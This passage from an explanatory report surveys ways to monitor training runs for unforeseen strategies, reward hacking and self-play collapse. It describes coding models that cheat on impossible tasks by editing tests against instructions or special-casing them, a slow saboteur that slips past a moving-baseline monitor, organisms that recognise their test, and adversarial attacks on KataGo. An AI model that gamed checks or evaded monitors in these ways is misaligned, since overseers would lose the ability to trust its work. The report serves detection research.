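Updating the baseline during training removes many of these alarms, but it can hide gradual changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five language-model agents that kept learning from one another. A fixed baseline set off repeated alarms as the group learned, while one based on the latest 200 iterations did not. The moving baseline made it easy to detect a saboteur that changed its behaviour over 10 iterations. When the saboteur took 800 iterations to make the same change, the baseline moved with it and the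 group's measurements stayed largely within the alarm limits. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can avoid this tradeoff.

The tradeoff is less discouraging for capability jumps because they happen quickly by definition. The baseline has to cover a longer period than the strategy takes to spread, or the jump will become part of the baseline. Baker and colleagues don't report how long box surfing took to go from lucky accident to regular use, so even with their data it would be hard to choose the period with confidence.

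Another approach is to predict each measurement from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the errors. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that when measurements of deployed language models depend on their own history, an alarm should look for a change in that dependence. In the box example, a forecast that follows the trend would account for the steady rise of one centimetre. Reward would be a poor candidate for this method. On the reinforcement learning curves that Zhao and colleagues studied, the best curve-fitting method in their main comparison had an error only 13% lower than repeating the last value, and the best language model's error was 43% lower.

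### Watching forty metrics

A developer who doesn't know what is coming has to watch many statistics, and the false alarms add up. With 40 metrics, 100 checkpoints and a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, the expected number is

$$40 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 40$$

in a run where nothing unusual happens. Related metrics tend to give their false alarms together, but this does not change the average.

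Some published detectors allow an even higher rate of false alarms. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) sets the threshold for one of its reward-hacking detectors at the 90th percentile of anomaly scores from training data. If a healthy run resembles that data, one check in ten will raise an alarm.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole run below 5%, the developer can divide 5% by the 4,000 checks, which allows each check a 1 in 80,000 chance of a false alarm. For normally distributed measurements, this raises the limit from 2.6 standard deviations to about 4.4. A jump of 3.5 standard deviations, which would be conspicuous on a single chart, would no longer trigger an alarm.

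CUSUM takes longer to detect a change when extra metrics are monitored. According to the approximation in Xie and colleagues' survey, the average delay grows with the logarithm of the permitted time between false alarms. Making each of 40 charts 40 times less prone to false alarms adds ln 40, or about 3.7, to the threshold. After a shift of one standard deviation, the total climbs by 0.5 per measurement, so the alarm comes about seven measurements later, or about 30 later for a shift half as large. Adding metrics that are unlikely to respond to a new strategy therefore delays the detection of changes in the others.

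The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after each one. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on training an openly documented language model, describes a monitor for sudden rises in the training loss with two sets of thresholds. Crossing the lower set sends staff a message. Crossing the stricter set, which covers a longer stretch of training, also restarts the job automatically. In hide-and-seek, 40 false alarms before surf defence would have meant one about every three hours. Somebody could easily watch ten episodes after each alarm, but retraining the agent on five skill tests each time would take far too much compute.

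### Alarms on real training runs

In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested alarms on agents that were still learning. One agent saw the colour of the goal and sent a message that the other used to find it. After 20,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the colours of the landmarks or the landmark that earned the reward. Their detector compared recent returns with slightly older ones, and they ran it on three training runs for each kind of change.

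On raw returns, the detector flagged each kind of change in only one of three runs, after thousands of episodes. Smoothing the returns beforehand cut the average delay to 104 episodes for the change of reward and 52 for the change of colours. But this version raised about 300 alarms before the change, or one every 67 episodes. At that rate, an alarm would follow any random moment about as quickly, so these short delays are hardly evidence that it detected the changes.

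The researchers' preferred version adds a step that emphasises abrupt movements. It raised an alarm about 250 to 260 episodes after the change. Beforehand it had raised roughly ten alarms, or one every 2,000 episodes, so the later alarm was probably a response to the change. However, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva changed the task from outside, whereas in self-play the agents themselves change, and a new strategy may barely affect the return.

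Training failures are another useful comparison because researchers can collect many examples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. The signs include a steady fall in entropy (the variety in the model's choices) and a sudden rise in KL divergence (how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model). The guide advises developers to set a limit for each quantity before the run and act as soon as the run crosses either one.

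When Zhao and colleagues included runs that did not fail, the results were less encouraging. They compared 100 failing runs with 200 similar healthy ones and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. Apart from a limit on KL divergence, the best monitor was a standard machine-learning method applied to statistics of the curves, which caught 41% of the failures in advance. Language models that also saw the description and code caught 36%. The KL limit did better, but partly because Zhao and colleagues had used KL divergence to classify 38 of the runs as failures.

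Both accounts can be right, because entropy may fall before most failures and also in many runs that turn out well. Someone who investigates only failed runs will keep finding the warning sign without learning how often it would have been a false alarm. The problem is worse for capability jumps, because there is no comparable collection of runs with and without unforeseen strategies on which to test a monitor.

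A monitor's success also depends on what it compares. Wang and colleagues tested two monitors that judged the model's written reasoning one step at a time, and both missed the reward hacking in three of six runs. An AI agent found the hacking in all six by comparing early outputs with late ones, forming a hypothesis about what had changed and searching for where the change began. Its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. A self-praising answer can look normal on its own, but the pattern is much easier to see next to answers from 300 steps earlier.

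That method uses a log that already contains the late outputs. During a live run, the agent would have to repeat the comparison as new checkpoints arrived, and soon after the onset it would have only a few altered answers to compare. The onset can also be uncertain. Wang and colleagues defined it by two thresholds, one for the gap between biased and unbiased reward and one for how common the trick was among high-scoring answers. In one run, reasonable choices of these thresholds put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443, so an alarm at step 383 could count as 82 steps late or 60 steps early.

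## Physics exploits and reward exploits: checking for what should not happen

When developers can name an event that should never happen, a single occurrence is enough to raise an alarm, whereas an alarm on an average needs many measurements because ordinary variation can hide a small shift. Checks for such events, called invariant checks, are especially useful against simulator exploits, in which agents do things that the simulator's designers thought they had ruled out.

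### Exploits of simulators and how people noticed them

The hide-and-seek agents found other exploits besides box surfing. Baker and colleagues write that their agents were very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the environment. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several exploits from OpenAI's announcement. Hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Hiders ran endlessly only in rare cases, and the team discouraged this with a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

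Baker and colleagues do not say how they noticed these exploits. Anyone watching the right episode would have seen a hider disappear into the distance, but a rare behaviour might take thousands of episodes to appear.

Better accounts of discovery come from digital evolution, in which a program makes randomly altered copies of candidate designs, scores them and keeps the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose programs surprised them.

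In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft landing on a carrier. A good design had to stop the plane quickly without overstressing the plane or its pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Nobody could find a bug in the evolutionary program, which left the simulator as the likely cause. The designs produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored number rolled over to zero and the program scored the result as a perfectly gentle landing.

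Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, scoring each by how far its lowest block rose from the ground. Some extremely tall creatures scored almost ten times higher than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were long poles with heavy heads. Instead of jumping, they kicked off and fell head first, which swung their feet high into the air.

Karl Sims's simulated swimmers exploited a calculation error that grew when body parts moved fast. By twitching small parts rapidly, they swam at plainly unrealistic speeds.

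In the first two cases, somebody looked more closely because the score was implausibly good. An exploit that improved the score by 5% would not have raised suspicion, and Lehman and colleagues could collect only exploits that somebody had noticed. Box surfing would have been hard to catch from the scores, because it lowered the hiders' reward much as ramp use had done before.

### Writing an invariant check

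Energy is a good quantity to check because no strategy should be able to create it. If $E_t$ is the total energy of all the bodies at step *t*, and $W_t$ is the work that their motors do during that step, then

$$E_{t+1} - E_t \le W_t + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small allowance for rounding errors.

A weight on a spring shows how rapid twitching can break this rule. Sims's simulator used Euler's method, which in its simplest form treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. For a spring, this multiplies the energy by $1 + (\omega h)^2$ at every step, where *h* is the length of the step and $\omega$ measures how fast the weight oscillates. If $\omega h$ is 0.01, the energy grows by 0.01% per step, which is easy to overlook. A weight that oscillates ten times as fast gains 1% per step and doubles its energy in 70 steps.

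A check for overlapping bodies would catch a different exploit that Lehman and colleagues describe. To save computing time, a simulator of soft robots used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and the resulting vibration moved them along. The check needs some tolerance, since simulated bodies often overlap slightly when they touch.

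Each check detects only violations of the rule it tests. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and their program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model to prevent this. The next result broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Checking positions is easier, but the developer has to decide which agents and objects to check. The 10-point penalty in hide-and-seek applied to agents that left the area, so it would not have covered a ramp that ended up outside while the agents stayed in. In a simpler version of the game, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking objects outside.

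Building a check into the reward or the selection process creates pressure for agents to evade it. In one of Lehman and colleagues' cases, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. The system tested every mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began rising again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test, which always used the same inputs, and to stop replicating during it. A check that only alerts staff avoids this direct pressure, although staff could create a similar effect if they repeatedly make corrections in response to the alerts.

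### A check for box surfing

Tracking how far agents travel without touching the floor or a ramp would probably have caught box surfing. The simulator adds up the horizontal distance an agent travels while touching neither, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds three metres before the agent touches either again. The threshold is a guess. It has to allow for a seeker jumping from a ramp into a shelter, but a seeker crossing the arena on a box should easily exceed it.

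This check could have detected surfing long before it became common. If seekers had surfed in one episode out of 100,000, then at 3.9 million episodes an hour the check would have found about 39 cases every hour, while the average box movement would hardly have changed. It might therefore have been a leading indicator, though nobody has counted how often seekers surfed by accident before they learned to do it regularly.

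To write the check, someone would have had to notice their own assumption that agents move by pushing against the ground, though they would not have needed to imagine surfing or even think about boxes. Anyone who knew that the movement force also worked in mid-air would probably have corrected the simulator instead. The most useful checks may therefore be for assumptions that seem too obvious to test.

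More general checks would have missed box surfing. Quanta Magazine reports that the simulator prevented agents from walking through walls or occupying the same space, and surfing involves neither. The box stays inside the arena. No energy appears from nowhere either, because the work is done by the agent's movement force, which is a legitimate input to the simulator. The simulator was working as programmed, and surfing violated only an assumption that nobody had programmed into it.

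Some strategies violate no assumption about physics, even an unstated one. In the food-protection game, for example, hiders trapped the seekers in a corner with boxes, as people could do with real ones.

### Success where nobody should succeed

Checking for an outcome believed to be impossible can reveal a strategy that no one has described in advance. In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved walking styles for a six-legged robot. Their program measured how often each foot touched the ground and kept the fastest style it found for each combination of the six values. The team expected no result for the combination in which no foot ever touched the ground. When one appeared, they watched the video and saw the robot walking upside down on its elbows. This was a legitimate solution, so the result showed only that the researchers' belief had been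 wrong.

Researchers now apply the same idea to language models that write code. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, defines a task as impossible if no solution consistent with its specification passes its visible tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) creates such tasks from ordinary programming exercises by changing the expected answer in one test or making two tests contradict each other, so a model can pass only by cheating.

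The models cheated in four ways:

- They changed the tests despite instructions not to.
- They wrote programs that recognised particular tests and gave the required answers.
- They kept count of how often a test had called a function, so that they could return different answers to the same question.
- They returned a special object programmed to count as equal to anything.

Impossible tasks can reveal cheating even when their designers did not anticipate the trick. A developer could include such tasks in the tests for every checkpoint. If a model cheats on 1% of attempts, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But the method detects only cheating on tests, and a model might learn to recognise impossible tasks, as Ofria's organisms came to recognise their test environment.

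The evidence also must be stored where the agent cannot change it. In another evolutionary experiment, a program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring software then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. Researchers became suspicious when many perfect scores suddenly appeared. *Truthgate* guards against this by rerunning the tests outside the agent's sandbox and keeping a signed log of every tool the agent used.

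### When the stated reward rises and behaviour gets worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study of reward hacking, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on proxy rewards, which stand in for what the designers want, and then scored them by the true reward. In the study's best-known example, a car stops on a slip road. This breaks no physical law, and real cars sometimes do it.

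The team used four simulated environments, in which agents controlled some of the cars on a road, set social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, played the Atari game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. The team wrote nine proxies for these environments. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a similar one, and one measured traffic speed on only part of the road.

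In the merging task, the true reward depended on average commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their car on the slip road and never merged. For example, if 20 cars all travel at 17 metres per second after a merge, the average speed is 17. If one car stops and the other 19 travel at 20, the average rises to 19, even though the stopped car never completes its commute.

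The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies as networks grew. For four of these, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour, which Pan and colleagues called a phase transition. But they trained a separate agent for each network size, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, so the jumps are differences between finished agents and do not show that any single agent changed suddenly during training. When they varied the length of training in Riverraid, the true reward first rose with the proxy, then fell.

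In most cases, the proxy and the true reward remained strongly correlated even in agents that were exploiting the proxy, so checking whether they usually agreed would have given little warning.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues wanted to detect such agents without access to the true reward. They gave their detectors a trusted policy, which people had verified as acceptable though not the best possible. Each detector runs the unknown agent and compares its action probabilities, *P*, with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation, *Q*. It makes this comparison at every step in the epidemic simulation and every tenth step in the traffic simulation.

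One measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\|Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac12 \sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The other is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define without the square root that textbooks usually include:

$$H(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

Suppose on one day of the epidemic the trusted policy would tighten restrictions with probability 0.1, loosen them with probability 0.1 and leave them alone with probability 0.8. The unknown agent gives these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.31, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.33, out of a maximum of 1.

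The detector scores a whole episode by either the mean of these distances or their range, and the two can rank agents in opposite orders. If the two policies differ this much on 10 days out of 200 and by only 0.01 on the others, the mean Hellinger distance is 0.026 and the range is 0.32. An agent that differs by a harmless 0.03 every day has a higher mean but a range of zero.

The table shows how well the detectors ranked policies in five tasks. Each percentage is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%.

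| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
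| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. The two based on means did little better than guessing on the agents that stopped their car. The range-based detector did best on the epidemic task, perhaps because the larger networks differed mainly in imposing restrictions earlier, but a developer would not have known in advance which detector to trust. The samples are also small, and the 88.1% represents 37 correct rankings out of 42 pairs. The team had also left out policies that were hard to classify.

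A policy can also be far from the trusted policy without being harmful. In the epidemic simulation, the larger networks' early restrictions kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, and they counted as a failure only because the true reward included political cost. This problem is worse in self-play, where the natural trusted policy is an earlier checkpoint, because every useful thing the agent learns moves it further from that checkpoint.

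Comparing actions can also miss the most telling difference, which is often where the agent ends up. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) returns to the traffic example and points out that human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road. It proposes comparing occupancy measures instead. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on that work, defines the occupancy measure as

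$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

This is roughly the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action *a* in situation *s*, with the discount $\gamma$ giving later steps less weight. Both works compare a policy's occupancy measure with a reference policy's using the chi-squared divergence, the sum of $(\mu - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2/\mu_{\text{ref}}$. If time spent stopped on the slip road rises from 0.1% to 20%, the divergence is about 40. If time spent in the left of two lanes rises from 40% to 60%, the divergence is only 0.17, although both changes are about 20 percentage points.

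They use this divergence as a penalty during training, but developers could also monitor it. Monitoring it might have helped detect box surfing, because seekers had presumably spent little time on top of moving boxes before. Developers would still have had to divide the arena into situations that a program can count, and a division that ignored height would have missed the change.

### Detecting the onset of reward hacking, 2025–2026

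Language model developers still use a version of the trusted-policy comparison when they track KL divergence from the base model. According to *What Broke & Why*, a sudden rise in this divergence is often a sign of reward hacking, though it can also mean that training has become unstable.

In much recent research, researchers plant a known loophole in the training task so that they can tell when a model starts using it. Even then, the measured onset of hacking depends on the definition. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step where at least half of the model's attempts are hacks, while another study described below requires 25% at two consecutive evaluations.

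Chance differences between runs add further uncertainty about onset. When SimHack used five real runs to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, the error was 23.5%.

Answers from early in a run may give some warning of when hacking will start. Wang and colleagues, who gave their judge models known biases, examined answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. They calculated the odds that a successful answer already contained the rewarded trick and divided them by the odds for an unsuccessful answer. The two runs with the lowest ratios, 0.53 and 0.57, began hacking at steps 478 and 460. The three runs with ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 began between steps 68 and 116.

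A likely explanation is that training reinforces a trick along with the good answers in which it happens to appear. But the pattern comes from only six runs, and a developer has to know the trick to calculate the ratio. Developers may also have little time to respond after onset, since in all but one run the trick became at least 40% more common within 100 steps.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before it starts hacking. They trained language models on programming problems with incomplete tests that contained three known loopholes. In their main experiment, they showed each checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter model the same set of solutions and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get past them. Two other language models graded the answers.

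The model's score for judging correctness crossed the researchers' threshold first, at about step 27, followed by its score for predicting the tests at step 47 and its score for explaining exploits at step 103. A combined score, the share of hacked solutions for which the model did well on all three questions, reached 0.35 at step 124. Sustained hacking began about 40 steps later, at about step 164.

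The combined score helped predict later hacking even when behaviour looked normal. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores were hacking only 25% of the time after the same interval. The model's written reasoning omitted about a third of the exploit knowledge that direct questioning revealed.

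Beigi and colleagues then replaced the faulty tests with complete ones for a model that was already hacking. Its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, while the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. Before then, a developer who counted only hacks would have thought the problem was solved. But a high score does not mean that hacking is imminent, since it also stayed high while the complete tests kept hacking rare.

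This is better evidence for a leading indicator than anything from hide-and-seek, but it has limits as a live alarm. The 40-step lead depends on a threshold of 0.35 that the researchers call descriptive, although nearby thresholds gave the same order of events. The questions also relied on a prepared set of hacked solutions.

Signals inside the network appeared four to seven steps before the corresponding answers. But Beigi and colleagues found them using examples from step 200, after hacking had become common, so nobody on a first run could have calculated the signals when they appeared.

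Another approach is to create examples of hacking beforehand. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its monitor on the internal activity of a harmless model and one trained entirely on reward hacking. It then applies the monitor to models whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. Developers don't have to wait for a run to go wrong, but they still need examples of the kind of hacking they want to detect.

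## Self-play scores that hide change

Developers can use match results without naming a forbidden event or collecting examples of hacking, and self-play produces them anyway. But a match measures only the difference between two players, which can stay the same while both of them change a great deal.

Suppose two agents, Pink and Green, start equally strong and train against each other. Pink will win about half the games if both agents gain 300 Elo points, if neither changes, or if both lose 300. Pink's win rate changes only when one agent gets ahead, and then the other usually catches up.

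### A collapse at a steady 50%

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) reports a case in which two agents with separate networks learned at the same time and both got worse. The agents move around a 10 by 10 grid, and each colours the squares it stands on. An agent can also lock its square so that the opponent cannot recolour it. Whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins.

Singh also tested Pink against a player that chose its moves at random and took no part in training. Pink won 73.5% of these games at episode 8,000 but only 21.6% at episode 12,000, less than half of what a second random player would have won. Over the same period, Pink's win rate against Green stayed near 50%. Singh attributes this to each agent learning to counter the other's habits and becoming worse at playing anyone else.

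Self-play results can even look like a breakthrough when the agent plays poorly. In another run, Singh gave the network raw numbers instead of scaling them to between 0 and 1. By episode 8,400 Pink was winning 97% to 100% of its recent training games, but at episode 12,000 it beat the random player in only 12.6% of games.

To address the collapse, Singh replaced Green with the random player in 20% of training episodes. Ten runs with this change averaged 77.1% against the random player, ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%. But an opponent used in training is no longer an independent test, so a developer who adopts this remedy needs a different opponent for measurement. Evidence for the original collapse also comes from a single run of one small game.

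Regular testing would have taken little time. Singh's computer played about 35 episodes a minute, so 100 games against the random player would have taken about three minutes, compared with half an hour for 1,000 training episodes. A win rate from 100 games is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. If the decline was steady, the win rate fell 13 points per 1,000 episodes, and two or three tests would have made the decline obvious.

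### Fixed reference opponents

The random player is the simplest fixed reference opponent. Its main limit is that once an agent beats it in nearly every game, further progress hardly changes the score. By the Elo formula, an agent rated 400 points above the reference scores 91%, while leads of 800 and 1,200 points give 99% and 99.9%. In 100 games, an agent at 99% loses about one and an agent at 99.9% probably loses none, which is too small a difference to tell them apart, even though the stronger agent would score 91% against the weaker.

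Developers can avoid saturation by testing the agent against frozen checkpoints of several strengths and adding a stronger one whenever the agent starts winning almost every game. They should keep the weak checkpoints too, because a drop in performance against a very weak opponent revealed the collapse in Singh's game.

In hide-and-seek, hiders frozen at 300 million episodes would have been a useful reference for the seekers. These hiders locked the ramps but left boxes unlocked and, being frozen, could not have adapted to box surfing. The seekers' score against them should have risen when surfing became common and stayed high, whereas the training reward also depended on what the live hiders were learning.

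### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

Results against even a good set of reference opponents are hard to summarise in one number if some strategies beat each other in a cycle. Each row of this invented example gives one strategy's win rate against the others.

| Strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
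| C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

No three ratings can predict these results, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Elo would give all three the same rating and predict even matches, although every match between different strategies is lopsided.

The ratings also depend on which other agents are in the pool. If the pool contains eight copies of B and one of C, A wins 81% of its games on average and looks excellent, even though A itself has not changed.

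Rating each checkpoint only against the previous one is worse still. Suppose training moves from C to B, then to A, then back to C, and each new checkpoint beats its predecessor 90% of the time, so its rating rises by 382 Elo points. After three steps the agent plays exactly as it did at the start, but its rating is 1,145 points higher.

Developers can tell a returning strategy from a new one by keeping the full table of results between checkpoints. When strategy C returns, it beats the latest checkpoint, loses to an older one, and ties with its earlier version. A new strategy should have a row unlike any before it.

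### The strategy that self-play missed in Go

Some researchers have argued that games such as Go become less cyclic as players get stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports an exception in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. Its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 GPU.

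The researchers trained a new network, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against an early KataGo checkpoint and moved to stronger ones as it began to win.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game by passing while behind on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped it completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, enough search to play well beyond the level of the best humans. With 10 million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Its estimate of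 its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo's self-play ratings could not have revealed them, because a rating reflects a strategy only after one of the players starts using it. If a checkpoint had discovered the ring attack during training, it would have easily beaten its predecessors and its rating would have jumped.

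Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried one, adding ring positions to its training. The researchers tried the other two, which were nine alternating rounds of defence and attack and a different type of neural network. New adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause. An agent may have little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way.

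The alternating rounds also show that good results against past opponents don't rule out losses to new ones. A newly trained adversary won 81% of its games against the final defender, even though that defender had beaten all eight of the adversaries it had trained against since the first round. A developer who saw only the earlier results might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### What it costs to measure exploitability

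Exploitability expresses how badly the best possible opponent could beat an agent. For a policy $\pi$ it is

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the expected score of an opponent $\pi'$ against $\pi$, and *v* is the score that the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and the players take turns going first, *v* is one half. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 0.5, because paper wins every time. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of zero.

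Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for some small games. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so they can only train an attacker and use its score as a lower bound. The 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

The table compares the compute used for several attacks with the compute that had gone into the version of KataGo under attack.

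| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of KataGo's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early passing | no search | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14% |
| New non-ring attack on a version that had trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| New ring attack after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Final attacker from those nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

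These amounts of compute are small for attacking a finished system but large for routine monitoring. Testing 20 checkpoints at 14% each would take 2.8 times as much compute as the training run, and even at 5% each it would take as much as the run itself. Reusing an old attacker can reduce this. Wang and colleagues needed about half their original compute to adapt the ring attack to a version of KataGo that had trained against it, and the adapted attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

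A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. In three of the nine rounds, the adversary did poorly against the defender it was supposed to exploit. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders were no more robust than the last one, because the final adversary beat them all. The adversaries in those three rounds had got stuck during training.

Unlike a rating, an attacker trained separately against a frozen agent can find a strategy that the main run has not yet discovered, so it might give early warning of a capability jump. In hide-and-seek, for example, a developer could have trained separate seekers against frozen hiders to look for other strategies that the arena allowed. But nobody knows whether those seekers would have found box surfing sooner than the main run did.

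### Language models that set their own problems

Language models can do self-play without a game if they write problems for themselves. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained single models to be both proposer and solver, using no problems or answers from people. The training loop has four steps:

1. As the proposer, the model looks at a few earlier tasks and creates a new one, usually a short Python program with an input.
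2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a module from a forbidden list or gives different outputs when run twice.
3. As the solver, the model sees part of the task and has to supply the rest. It may have to predict the output (deduction), find an input that produces a given output (abduction), or write a program that fits a set of examples (induction).
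4. The interpreter checks the answer, and training updates the model in both roles.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, while one it always or never solves earns nothing. Both roles also lose points for badly formatted responses. The loop started from a single program that returned its input unchanged. A coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised only on programming tasks.

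The solver's success rate has the same weakness as a win rate against oneself. If it stays at 50%, the model may be solving harder and harder problems or may have stopped improving. Zhao and colleagues observed that when one role's reward rose, the other's often fell. They therefore needed other measurements, including fixed benchmarks, the complexity of the proposed programs and how much these programs differed from earlier ones. Complexity and diversity increased, although neither was part of the reward.

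Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, in effect used a fixed reference opponent for the proposer. They gave both the original model and the trained one 800 deduction problems from different points in training. Later problems were harder, so the proposer had changed. The solver's success rate during training could not have shown this.

*Absolute Zero* also reports that at step 132, while proposing a task, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and reported several worrying passages from the same model. The proposer gets the most reward when the solver usually fails, so talk of outsmarting machines fits the task and is weak evidence of any wider aim. But no score would have revealed such a passage,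 so a developer could find it only by reviewing transcripts.

Counting rejected programs would have been a simple additional check. The forbidden list includes modules that can start other processes or read system settings, and the proposer's instructions list these modules. Repeated attempts to use them would be worth investigating, even though the filter blocks those attempts.

### Signs of collapse in language-model self-play

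Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied what happens when the filter on proposed tasks fails. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in a similar loop but rewarded the solver for agreeing with itself. The solver answered each problem 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that matched it. If all 16 answers were wrong but identical, each received the maximum reward.

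The researchers then let through a fixed fraction of the programs that should have failed the filter, and tracked the gap between the self-agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks. With a perfect filter, the gap was 0.16. When the filter let through 5% of bad programs, the gap rose to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% when the filter let through 20% of bad programs, but it was 0.4% when the filter let through 40%.

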